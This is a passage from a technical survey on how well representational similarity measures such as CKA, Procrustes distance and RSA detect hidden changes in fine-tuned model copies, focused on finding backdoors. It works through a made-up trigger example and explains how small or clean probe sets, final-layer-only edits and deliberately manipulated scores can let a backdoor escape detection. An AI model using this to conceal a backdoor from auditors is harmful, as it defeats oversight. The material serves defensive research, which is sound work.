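| Training seed and deleted components | Probing accuracy, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
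| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA ranked first when the activations differed mainly in which layer they came from, but it did worse than other measures when the differences lay in small components. Procrustes distance was always close to the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for developing better ones.

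The third row comes closest to comparing fine-tuned copies. It uses 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT model, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs designed to mislead them, in which the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first.

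The researchers computed all the distances from ordinary pairs, yet the distances partly tracked accuracy on misleading pairs. Activations on ordinary inputs can therefore carry some information about behaviour on other inputs, which is encouraging for an investigator who has no triggered inputs. CKA tracked this accuracy least closely of the three distances, and the difference was statistically significant at most layers. However, nobody had trained these copies to look alike on ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor attacker has a strong incentive to keep ordinary behaviour unchanged.

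In the last two rows, the pretraining seed varied as well, and none of the measures did well. Results were no better on an image benchmark. Across 100 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

### No measure wins every test

*ReSi* extended this kind of test to 24 measures and 14 network architectures. Two of its six tests use models that differ only in their training seed, and compare similarity scores with differences in the models' accuracy and individual predictions. Three others use groups of models, with each group deliberately trained in a different way, and check whether scores are higher within a group than between groups. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower scores.

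CKA ranked first on language models, but averaged over the tests it ranked eighth on image networks and eleventh on networks that process graphs. The results also vary a great deal within a single network. The next table gives some of them for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image network, on photographs. Besides CKA and Procrustes distance, it includes RSA and Jaccard similarity, which measures how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The figures for predictions are Spearman correlations. In the other rows, 1 means the scores separated the groups of models perfectly.

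| Test | Network | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in predictions | BERT | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Differences in predictions | ResNet18 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Training on random labels | BERT | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Training on random labels | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | BERT | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
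| Reliance on a shortcut | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shortcut test most resembles a backdoor. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training data that indicated the label, and varied how often it was correct. A network that relies on this feature is much like one that has learned a trigger. All four measures separated the groups perfectly for ResNet18, but CKA did poorly for BERT.

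The probe set in this test also contained the artificial feature, attached at random. The ResNet18 result therefore shows what a score can detect when the probe set contains the trigger, which a defender usually can't arrange. *ReSi* used only the last hidden layer, so it doesn't show how well the measures would work across a whole layer profile.

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) improves on some of these results. It converts each layer's similarities into the probabilities of a random walk, in which a step from one input to another is more likely if the layer represents the two similarly. Multiplying the probability matrices of several layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer, and CKA then compares the combined walks of two networks. This raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 on Ding and colleagues' antonym test, and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the numerical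 test. But for ResNet18 in *ReSi*, the correlation with differences in accuracy dropped from 0.36 to 0.17. The method also produces one score for several layers, so it is less useful for finding the layer an attacker changed.

Another option is to use several measures at once. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that a combination separated models by architecture and training method more clearly than any single measure. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compared how well individual measures separate families of models, and recommends choosing a measure according to the distinction researchers want to make. Measures that separate model families well, alone or combined, may still miss a small change planted in one model.

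### High scores between networks that learned different things

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues compared three networks that had little in common apart from their architecture. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and another on the same images with random labels, so it could only memorise which label went with which image. They left the third at its random starting weights.

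In the early layers, the normally trained network had a high CKA with the other two across five random seeds. Yet the filters in the first two layers looked completely different in the three networks. Davari and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations and confirmed that the features were not equally useful.

Early layers probably score high because they stay close to the input. Two photographs that are both mostly blue sky resemble each other before any network has processed them, and even random filters tend to preserve such broad similarities. These similarities account for much of the variance, so they dominate CKA. A high score in an early layer may therefore reflect the photographs more than what either network has learned.

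Interpreting a layer profile requires knowing the score that unrelated networks reach in each layer, because that score differs from layer to layer. Suppose the first layer of a suspect copy scores 0.95 and the last scores 0.7. If an untrained network also scored 0.9 in the first layer, these scores would be much weaker evidence that the attacker left the first layer alone and concentrated on the last.

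### A backdoor seen through different probe sets

The tests so far involve changes that affect most inputs at least slightly. A backdoor can affect only inputs that contain the trigger, and the score then depends on how many of those inputs are in the probe set. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

For example, a layer might have 100 neurons whose activations on clean inputs vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The original doesn't react to the trigger. The copy gives the same activations as the original, except that the trigger adds 10 to the first neuron's output.

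That is enough for a working backdoor. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the next layer takes the first neuron's output and subtracts 5. If the clean activations follow a normal distribution, this second neuron is active on about one clean input in 3.5 million and on almost every triggered input. Later layers can use its output to predict the attacker's chosen class, and clean accuracy stays the same.

Let *q* be the share of triggered inputs in the probe set, and assume that the set is large enough for sampling error not to matter. Linear CKA depends only on the covariances between neurons:

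$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|C_{XY}\|_F^2}{\|C_{XX}\|_F\,\|C_{YY}\|_F}$$

The original model's neurons are independent with variance 1, so $C_{XX}$ is the identity matrix, whose norm is √100 = 10. Whether an input contains the trigger is independent of the original model's activations, so the shift doesn't change the covariances between the two models. $C_{XY}$ is therefore also the identity matrix, and the numerator is 100.

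Only $C_{YY}$ changes. A quantity that equals 10 for a share *q* of the inputs and 0 for the rest has a variance of 100*q*(1 − *q*). This adds to the first neuron's variance of 1, while the other 99 variances stay the same. So

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100}{10\sqrt{99 + \big(1 + 100\,q(1-q)\big)^2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{99 + \big(1 + 100\,q(1-q)\big)^2}}$$

When 1% of the inputs contain the trigger, the first neuron's variance is 1.99 and CKA is 10/√102.96, or 0.986. When half of them contain it, the variance is 26 and CKA falls to 10/√775, or 0.36.

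The other scores follow from the same setup. RSA here means the Spearman correlation between Euclidean distances, and its values are approximate and assume normally distributed activations.

| Triggered share of the probe set | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Spearman, entry by entry | Spearman, Euclidean distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.9998 | 0.96 |
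| 10% | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

All the rows describe the same copy with the same backdoor. With a clean probe set, every score is exactly 1, and adding more clean inputs would not change that. If a defender happened to use the attacker's own training data as the probe set, poisoned at the 0.3% that Tajalli and colleagues used for BadNets, CKA would still be 0.997. That drop could easily be too small to distinguish from the differences between benign copies.

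The entry-by-entry Spearman correlation stays high throughout because the trigger affects only one neuron in 100. Even when half of the inputs contain the trigger, only 0.5% of the matrix entries change.

When every input contains the trigger, CKA returns to 1, because the shift is the same for all inputs and centring removes it. *Lie Detector* (2025) detects backdoors by computing CKA between two models on triggered inputs. The reasoning is that learning the attacker's task must make a backdoored model's representations differ from a clean model's. This comparison would miss a uniform shift. It would detect the backdoor only if the trigger changed how the inputs relate to each other, for instance by giving photographs of different classes similar representations. A mixture of clean and triggered inputs would reveal both kinds of change.

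Procrustes similarity did better than CKA in the deletion test but does worse here. Deletion removes small components, which barely affect CKA. This backdoor adds variance in one direction until it far exceeds the variance in any other, and CKA magnifies the difference because it squares its weights.

This advantage disappears if the layer already has a dominant direction. Suppose one of the other neurons has a variance of 100 instead of 1, while the backdoor and the probe set stay the same. With half of the inputs triggered, the squared variances add up to 10,099 in the original and 10,774 in the copy, so CKA is √(10,099/10,774), or 0.97 instead of 0.36. Procrustes similarity is 0.94.

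Real backdoors are less regular than this illustration, but its basic assumption has some support. *UNIT* (2024) examined the neurons that mattered most for triggered inputs in one layer of a clean model and of models backdoored by a range of attacks. In the backdoored models, these neurons had much larger activations on triggered inputs than on clean ones, while in the clean model the two sets of activations were indistinguishable. The illustration also assumes that the trigger shifts every input's activations by the same amount. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) measures the average shift at each layer of a language model, but the shift for an individual input can be larger or smaller.

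The clean activations will usually differ a little too. The attacker's training keeps the copy's outputs correct on clean inputs, but the hidden layers can still change somewhat. A real copy would therefore score somewhat below 1 even on clean inputs, as a benign copy would.

Adding triggered inputs to the probe set doesn't help if the attack changes only the final layer. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks with different outputs must differ in their activations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. If the original network already has neurons that respond to a yellow square, an attacker could connect them to the wrong class by changing only the final layer's weights. Every hidden layer would then score exactly 1 on any probe set, and only the outputs or the final layer's weights would reveal the change.

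Scores also depend on the probe set even when no one has planted anything. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA between pairs of 64 image models on 23 image datasets. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity scored about the same on every dataset, but the scores of pairs in between varied considerably. RSA with Spearman correlation gave the same pattern.

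## Low scores without a change in behaviour

CKA can also fall sharply when a network's behaviour has not changed, which is a failure of specificity. This happens because directions of large variance dominate the score, even if the rest of the network does not use them. CKA neglects small components for the same reason.

### Shifting part of the activations

Davari and colleagues proved how far CKA can fall after one simple change. Take a layer's centred activations *X*, divide the inputs into two groups, and add the same vector to the activations of every input in one group. As that vector's length *c* grows, the linear CKA between the original and the shifted activations approaches

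$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA} = \frac{\rho(1-\rho)\,\|m_1-m_2\|^2}{E\|x\|^2}\;\sqrt{PR(X)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in the first group, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two groups' mean activations before the shift, and $E\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of an input's activation vector. The fraction is the share of the layer's variance that comes from the difference between the two means. For a random split it is close to 0, because the two groups have almost the same mean.

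The other factor contains the participation ratio,

$$PR(X) = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which estimates how many directions the activations spread over. It equals the number of neurons if all the principal components have the same variance, and 1 if a single component holds all the variance. In trained networks it is usually far below the number of neurons, so its square root rarely makes up for a small fraction.

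The limiting score does not depend on the direction of the shift. Once the shift is much larger than everything else, the similarities in the shifted layer reflect little besides which group each input belongs to. The score then depends on how strongly the original layer separated the two groups.

In the four-row example, suppose the first input, at (1, 0), moves very far away in the copy and the other three stay where they are. The two groups contain 1/4 and 3/4 of the inputs, and their means are (1, 0) and (−1/3, 0), so the numerator is 3/16 × 16/9 = 1/3. The average squared length is 1 and the participation ratio is 2, so the limit is √2/3, or about 0.47.

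With more inputs, a single outlier can lower the score much further. In a layer of 100 independent neurons, each with a variance of 1, and with a probe set of 10,000 inputs, moving the activation vector of one typical input far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001, even though the activations for the other 9,999 inputs do not change. But even halving the score requires moving that vector by about 400, which is forty times the typical length of an activation vector in this layer.

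### Why the next layer may not react

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 outputs 5.5 for inputs of 3 and 1. If the inputs become 13 and 21, the output is 26 − 21 + 0.5, which is 5.5 again. Shifting the inputs in the direction (1, 2) doesn't change the output, because the neuron's weight vector is at right angles to that direction.

A shift in one layer's activations has no effect on the next layer if it is orthogonal to the weight vector of every neuron there. When 512 neurons feed an output layer of 10, shifts in at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the output. If the next layer is as wide as the one before it, there may be no such direction, and in a ResNet the shortcuts also carry the shift to later layers. A shift in these layers can still leave the predicted class unchanged if its component in the directions that affect the output is small enough.

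The trigger in the earlier example caused this kind of shift by adding 10 to one neuron's output. With the trigger in half of the probe set, CKA was 0.36. If the next layer gave that neuron a weight of zero, there would be no backdoor, but CKA would still be 0.36.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's activations can change without changing its outputs. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer and derived every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible. In general, these solutions allow almost any hidden activations. For example, they chose weights that arranged the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. *Contravariance Theory* similarly shows that a linear map can predict one representation perfectly from another while their CKA tends to 0.

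Real networks probably have less freedom than this. Braun and colleagues found that, among the solutions with the smallest weights, the data fully determine how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. Networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights also have limited freedom. Training often penalises large weights, and a fine-tuned copy starts from the original's solution, so large changes that don't affect behaviour should be less common than is mathematically possible.

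### Clouds of points and CIFAR-10 images

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a second unit cube centred 1.1 away along one axis, so a flat boundary could separate the two clouds. They then moved the second cloud in a random direction. The points within each cloud kept their relative positions and the clouds stayed separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2.

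The theorem gives a CKA limit of 0.11 for this set-up. Most of the drop comes early. A shift of 10 reduces CKA to about 0.22, even though two random points from the same cloud are typically further apart than that, at 12.9.

CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell below 0.2, except when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance. The shift had no effect on the score at that bandwidth, but the same bandwidth did worst in the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues.

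The researchers then took the activations of a trained network's last hidden layer for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A linear classifier could sort these activations into the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They moved the activations of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA fell towards 0, even though the same classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly. Moving the activation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they moved it relatively far.

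Because the researchers made these shifts by hand, the experiments do not indicate how often they occur in practice.

### Outliers that arise in training

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) describes image networks that developed outliers on their own. In very deep or wide networks, a small group of images had values on the first principal component orders of magnitude above the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different random seed.

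Within each network, a long run of layers had almost the same first component, so CKA between those layers was very high. CKA between the layers of one network and those of the other was low. Removing the 10% of images with the largest values made the block of similar layers disappear in all three networks examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough.

If a single component holds nearly all the variance in each network, CKA is close to the squared correlation between those two components. Suppose one network's component is large for the 10% of images with blue backgrounds and near zero for the rest, while the other network's is large for a different 10%, with white backgrounds, and near zero for the rest. The correlation is −0.11 and CKA is 0.01, however similarly the two networks treat everything else.

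These dominant images need not matter for accuracy, since Nguyen and colleagues trained networks that didn't show the effect and did no worse on new images. They also found that the set of dominant images keeps changing during training, so benign fine-tuning might change it too and lower the score. However, networks that started from pretrained weights showed the effect less.

To check whether a few inputs caused a low CKA score, an investigator can remove the few per cent of inputs with the largest activations and compute CKA again. If the score recovers, those inputs caused the drop. They are worth inspecting, because a trigger can also make an input's activations unusually large.

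### Very large dimensions in transformers

In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, a few dimensions of the activations are much larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three dimensions often dominate the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between activations in models such as BERT and GPT-2. Other dimensions mattered more for the models' behaviour. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found the same kind of imbalance in five newer language models, where the largest dimension's average size was between 32 and 83 times the median.

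Dimensions with large variance affect CKA even more than they affect distances, because CKA squares the variances. If a layer has 100 independent dimensions and one has 50 times the standard deviation of each of the others, replacing the other 99 with noise of the same variance leaves CKA at 0.99998. Real layers are less extreme, but *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the top three principal components largely determine the CKA between layers.

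Centring removes the part of a large activation that is the same for every input, so a dimension has this influence only if it varies across the probe set. It varies a great deal if it is large only at certain tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that almost any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 when the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text. A single token near the start caused this, and the researchers excluded the first position from then on.

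One precaution is to remove the largest dimensions before computing CKA. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Perturbations Propagate* when they compared GPT-2's activations on clean text with its activations on text containing typos, replaced words or shuffled tokens. They removed the five dimensions with the highest variance on clean text from both sets of activations. They report CKA only after the removal, so its effect on their results is unknown.

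Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that removing the largest dimensions matters. They compared two language models of different sizes, which scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a mathematics test. CKA between the models' middle layers was about 0.98 and hardly depended on which two layers they compared. After they removed the largest 1% of dimensions, the layers that matched best were at more similar relative depths in the two models. The removal had a larger effect on the cosine similarity after a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, which fell from 0.88 to 0.29.

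The large dimensions may still be useful to a model. Yang and colleagues also trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's activations as well as its outputs. Leaving the large dimensions out of the comparison lowered its final score on the mathematics test from 54.75% to 42%. Timkey and van Schijndel suggest a milder correction, rescaling every dimension to the same variance. This keeps the large dimensions but gives dimensions that contain mostly noise as much weight as the others.

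Removing dimensions can reveal a backdoor or hide it. In the version of the trigger example where one neuron has variance 100, CKA was 0.97 when half of the inputs contained the trigger. Removing that neuron lowers the score to 0.36, which exposes the change. But removing the two neurons with the highest variance in the copy also removes the one that responds to the trigger, which raises CKA to exactly 1. Ranking the neurons by their variance in the original makes this mistake much less likely.

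### Networks altered to give chosen scores

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in one network and display the scores as a map. Davari and colleagues altered trained networks to make these maps show patterns they had chosen, while keeping the outputs nearly the same. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, before and after three such alterations.

| Network and type of CKA | Before | First and last layer made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
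|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, bandwidth 0.8 × median | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional, bandwidth 0.4 × median | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points when the researchers raised the scores, and sometimes by more when they lowered them. They also produced maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracy never below 85.3%. On corrupted images, the networks altered to change their linear CKA scores averaged between 65.5% and 66.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the original network.

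A plot of one altered network's activations showed that it had reached its new scores by moving some images from a single class far away from all the others. The theorem describes this kind of shift, although the researchers had not specified how the network should change.

A different probe set may not expose such an alteration. Davari and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 images to alter wide ResNets so that their maps resembled a narrow ResNet's. The resemblance remained when they recomputed the maps on scans of lymph node tissue. Keeping the probe set secret from the supplier therefore does not guarantee that the scores have not been manipulated.

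All these maps compare layers within one network. The researchers did not try to control the scores between a copy and its original, so their work does not show how easily an attacker could do that. A fine-tuned copy begins with a score of 1 at every layer, which would help an attacker who wanted high scores. An attacker could also lower scores deliberately, for example to draw attention to a layer that has nothing to do with the backdoor. The layer profile of a model from an untrusted source is therefore partly under the supplier's control. Davari and colleagues urge particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, for example with publicly available pretrained models.

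### Using more than one measure

Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that many applications may never encounter the shifts they describe. They advise computing several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures. They suggest adding measures that are simple to interpret, such as Procrustes distance or the share of inactive neurons, and plotting the activations where possible.

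In the example of the two clouds of points, after a shift of 10, CKA is 0.22, RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation is about 0.5, and Procrustes similarity is still 0.90. A gap this wide suggests that the change is large but confined to a few directions, which CKA alone would not show. Procrustes similarity loses this advantage with longer shifts, however, and its limit of 0.06 is even lower than CKA's.

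Measures based on nearest neighbours are less prone to these low scores. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, ran a similar test with two clouds of points and again got low CKA scores, including with a narrower Gaussian kernel. Scores stayed high for a version of CKA that counts only each point's nearest neighbours, and for their new measure, which also takes the order of the neighbours into account. The new measure ranked first on the image networks in *ReSi* but did not outperform ordinary CKA on language models.

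## Sampling bias and chance-level similarity

Two layers that have nothing in common can get a high CKA score if the probe set is small. Suppose each layer has 768 neurons whose activations vary independently. The two layers score about 0.88 with 100 probe inputs and about 0.07 with 10,000. The score approaches its true value of 0 only as the number of inputs grows without limit.

### Why unrelated layers agree

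The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. Suppose every activation in both layers is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's dot product with itself is a sum of *p* squares, so it is close to *p*. Its dot product with another input is a sum of *p* products with random signs, which has mean 0 and standard deviation √*p*. With 768 neurons, the diagonal entries are near 768 and the others are typically around ±28. Both Gram matrices therefore have a large diagonal and small entries elsewhere, even though the networks are unrelated.

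CKA multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The *n* diagonal products add up to about $np^2$, while the other products have random signs and mostly cancel. In the denominator, each matrix is multiplied by itself, so the off-diagonal entries are squared and contribute another $n(n-1)p$. Centring hardly changes these totals, so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n(n-1)p} \approx \frac{p}{n+p}$$

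For layers with different numbers of neurons, $p_X$ and $p_Y$, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the general form:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p_X)(1+n/p_Y)}}$$

Neurons in a trained network are correlated, which lowers the chance level. If the activations are normally distributed, the same calculation gives roughly the same formula, with the participation ratio in place of *p*. With 100 inputs, a layer of 768 neurons with a participation ratio of 20 would have a chance level of 0.17 rather than 0.88.

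RSA with Spearman correlation has a chance level of 0 because its list of distances leaves out the diagonal. The scores average exactly 0 over all possible shuffles of one network's inputs. Procrustes similarity, however, shares CKA's problem, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out, so a high Procrustes score on a small probe set does not confirm a high CKA score.

### How a small probe set hides a change

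Self-comparisons also inflate the score of layers that do have something in common, such as a layer and its fine-tuned version. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for two layers that share part of their signal and otherwise contain independent noise. If the probe set stays the same size while the layers get wider, CKA approaches 1 whatever the true value is. For a true value of *c*, the calculation above becomes

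$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p + nc}{p + n}$$

This is a weighted average of 1 and the true score, and the 1 gets more weight when there are few inputs. The table gives its values for a layer of 768 neurons.

| Probe inputs | True CKA 0.9 | True CKA 0.5 | Unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

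If a benign copy had a true score of 0.9 and an attacked copy 0.5, an investigator with 100 inputs would measure 0.99 and 0.94, so both copies would appear to have barely changed.

CKA also rises as the probe set shrinks for the trigger that adds 10 to one neuron's output. With half of the inputs triggered, CKA was 0.36, assuming a very large probe set. For the same backdoor, it would be about 0.61 with 50 inputs and about 0.75 with 20.

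The bias can also distort the shape of a layer profile. Suppose two layers both have a true score of 0.5, but one has a participation ratio of 50 and the other 500. With 100 inputs, their measured scores are 0.67 and 0.92, so the attack seems to have changed the first layer much more than the second.

### Debiased CKA

The remedy is to leave out the self-comparisons. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Chun and colleagues credit Song and colleagues with this corrected estimator of HSIC from 2012:

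$$\text{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}\right]$$

The first term adds up the entry-by-entry products, as before. The other two do the centring, still leaving out the diagonal. With at least four inputs per probe set, the estimates average out to the true HSIC over many random probe sets. Using this estimator for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA.

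Debiased CKA can be slightly negative. The usual estimate of HSIC can't fall below 0, so when the true value is 0, chance can only push it up. The corrected estimate averages 0 for unrelated layers, so some estimates must fall below 0 to balance those above it. For the independent neurons in the opening example, debiased CKA would typically be within about 0.03 of 0 with 100 inputs. A score of −0.01 means that the data show no similarity, not that the representations are opposites.

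The correction removes the systematic error but leaves the random error, which can be large. In the four-row example where CKA was 0.78, debiased CKA is exactly 1 because four inputs provide too little information to tell the two layers apart. The formula can be computed with four inputs, but the result is unreliable.

Both kinds of error become small with a big enough probe set. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons. As a check, the researchers shuffled the inputs so that the two sets of activations no longer matched, and debiased CKA was at most 0.00054. Without debiasing, chance-level CKA could still have been as high as 0.08 for the wider layer if its neurons varied independently.

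### Random matrices and shuffled brain data

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared the ordinary and debiased scores in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They filled two matrices with random numbers, each with 1,024 inputs. The first had 1,024 neurons, and they varied the second from 10 to 250,000 neurons. Ordinary CKA rose steadily as the second matrix got wider, while debiased CKA stayed at 0. The formula for unequal widths predicts that ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

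They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. One comparison used 720 images and functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood flow. The other used 1,854 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. As a control, they shuffled the recordings to pair each image with the response to a different image.

Shuffling should have destroyed any similarity, but ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. With or without shuffling, it also increased from the early layers of the networks to the late ones. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have mistaken that increase for a discovery about the brain. Debiased CKA was 0 for all the shuffled data. With the data in the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and 0 for MEG. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established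 finding that early visual areas best match early network layers and later areas best match later layers.

This is strong evidence against using ordinary CKA when there are more neurons than inputs. It is less informative about fine-tuned copies, because their true similarity to the original is usually high, which limits how much bias can inflate the score. But correcting the score takes almost no extra work, and researchers increasingly do it by default. For example, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) reports debiased CKA when comparing a language model's representations of 1,024 captions with an image model's representations of the pictures.

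### When some neurons are missing

Brain recordings have another source of error, because electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun and colleagues show that this pulls debiased CKA down. If $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the participation ratios of the full populations and researchers record $q_X$ and $q_Y$ neurons from them, then, for neurons scaled to equal variance, the measured score is roughly the true score multiplied by

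$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q_Y}\right)}}$$

If two identical populations each had a participation ratio of 300, and 200 neurons were recorded from each, their CKA score would be only 0.40. More probe inputs would not raise this score, because the formula does not include the number of inputs.

The cause is again self-comparison, this time of neurons. The denominator of CKA compares each population with itself, so every recorded neuron is also compared with itself, which makes the denominator too large. The numerator is unaffected because its neurons come from different populations. Chun and colleagues' estimator skips the terms in which the same neuron appears twice. They tested it on two separate sets of electrodes in the same visual area of one monkey, which should have a true score of about 1. With few electrodes, the ordinary and debiased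 scores were both far too low, while the new estimate stayed close to 1.

They also point out that the number of neurons still affects debiased CKA unless the real similarity is 0. This corrects Murphy and colleagues, who concluded that the number no longer matters because debiased CKA is 0 for unrelated data however many neurons there are.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) point out in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that an investigator can read out every neuron in an artificial network. Comparing an original network with its copy therefore doesn't normally need this correction. It becomes relevant if someone keeps only part of a layer to save memory, which is tempting with wide convolutional layers. Kang and colleagues reduced a ResNet18's activations to a small number of random combinations of neurons and compared these with the full layer. With few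 combinations, CKA was so low that they call it completely misleading.

Anyone who has to sample neurons when comparing a network with its fine-tuned copy should take the same positions in both. An unchanged layer then still scores 1, whereas different random subsets could make it look heavily altered.

### Centred kernel distance

CKA still has a small bias after all these corrections. The corrected HSIC is right on average, but CKA divides one HSIC by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator can remove the bias in every case.

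Their proof imagines one network in which all neurons respond to inputs in the same way, and another in which a share *s* of the neurons respond in that way and the rest respond in an unrelated way. The true CKA is then

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2s^2 - 2s + 1}}$$

A researcher who samples a fixed number of neurons from the second network learns about *s* only from the number of each kind in the sample. That count follows a binomial distribution, so the average result of any estimator is a polynomial in *s*. The true CKA is not a polynomial, because of the square root, so no estimator can be unbiased over a range of values of *s*. The same example rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance.

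Xiong and colleagues therefore study a related quantity that avoids division, the squared centred kernel distance (CKD). Divide each Gram matrix by its number of neurons, and let $h_{KL}$ again stand for the HSIC of *K* and *L*. Then

$$\text{CKD}^2 = h_{KK} + h_{LL} - 2h_{KL}$$

CKD is the straight-line distance between the two centred similarity functions whose angle CKA measures. CKD² is a linear combination of three HSICs, so unbiased estimates of these give an unbiased estimate of CKD². The corrected HSIC is enough if the investigator uses every neuron in the layer, but if the neurons are a sample, the two terms that compare a similarity function with itself also need the correction for sampled neurons.

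The paper also bounds the variance of the estimate. With *n* inputs and with $q_X$ and $q_Y$ sampled neurons, let $\epsilon = 1/n + 1/q_X + 1/q_Y$. Then

$$\text{Var} < C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2\right]$$

The constant *C* depends on how extreme the activations can be, but not on the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. This is surprising, because learning how a single neuron responds to all possible images takes a number of images that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Comparing two networks is easier because it only requires an average over pairs of images. The bound also tightens as the networks become more alike, which makes it useful for comparing lightly fine-tuned copies. But Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest valid *C*, so the bound shows how fast the error shrinks but can't be used as an error bar for a particular probe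 set.

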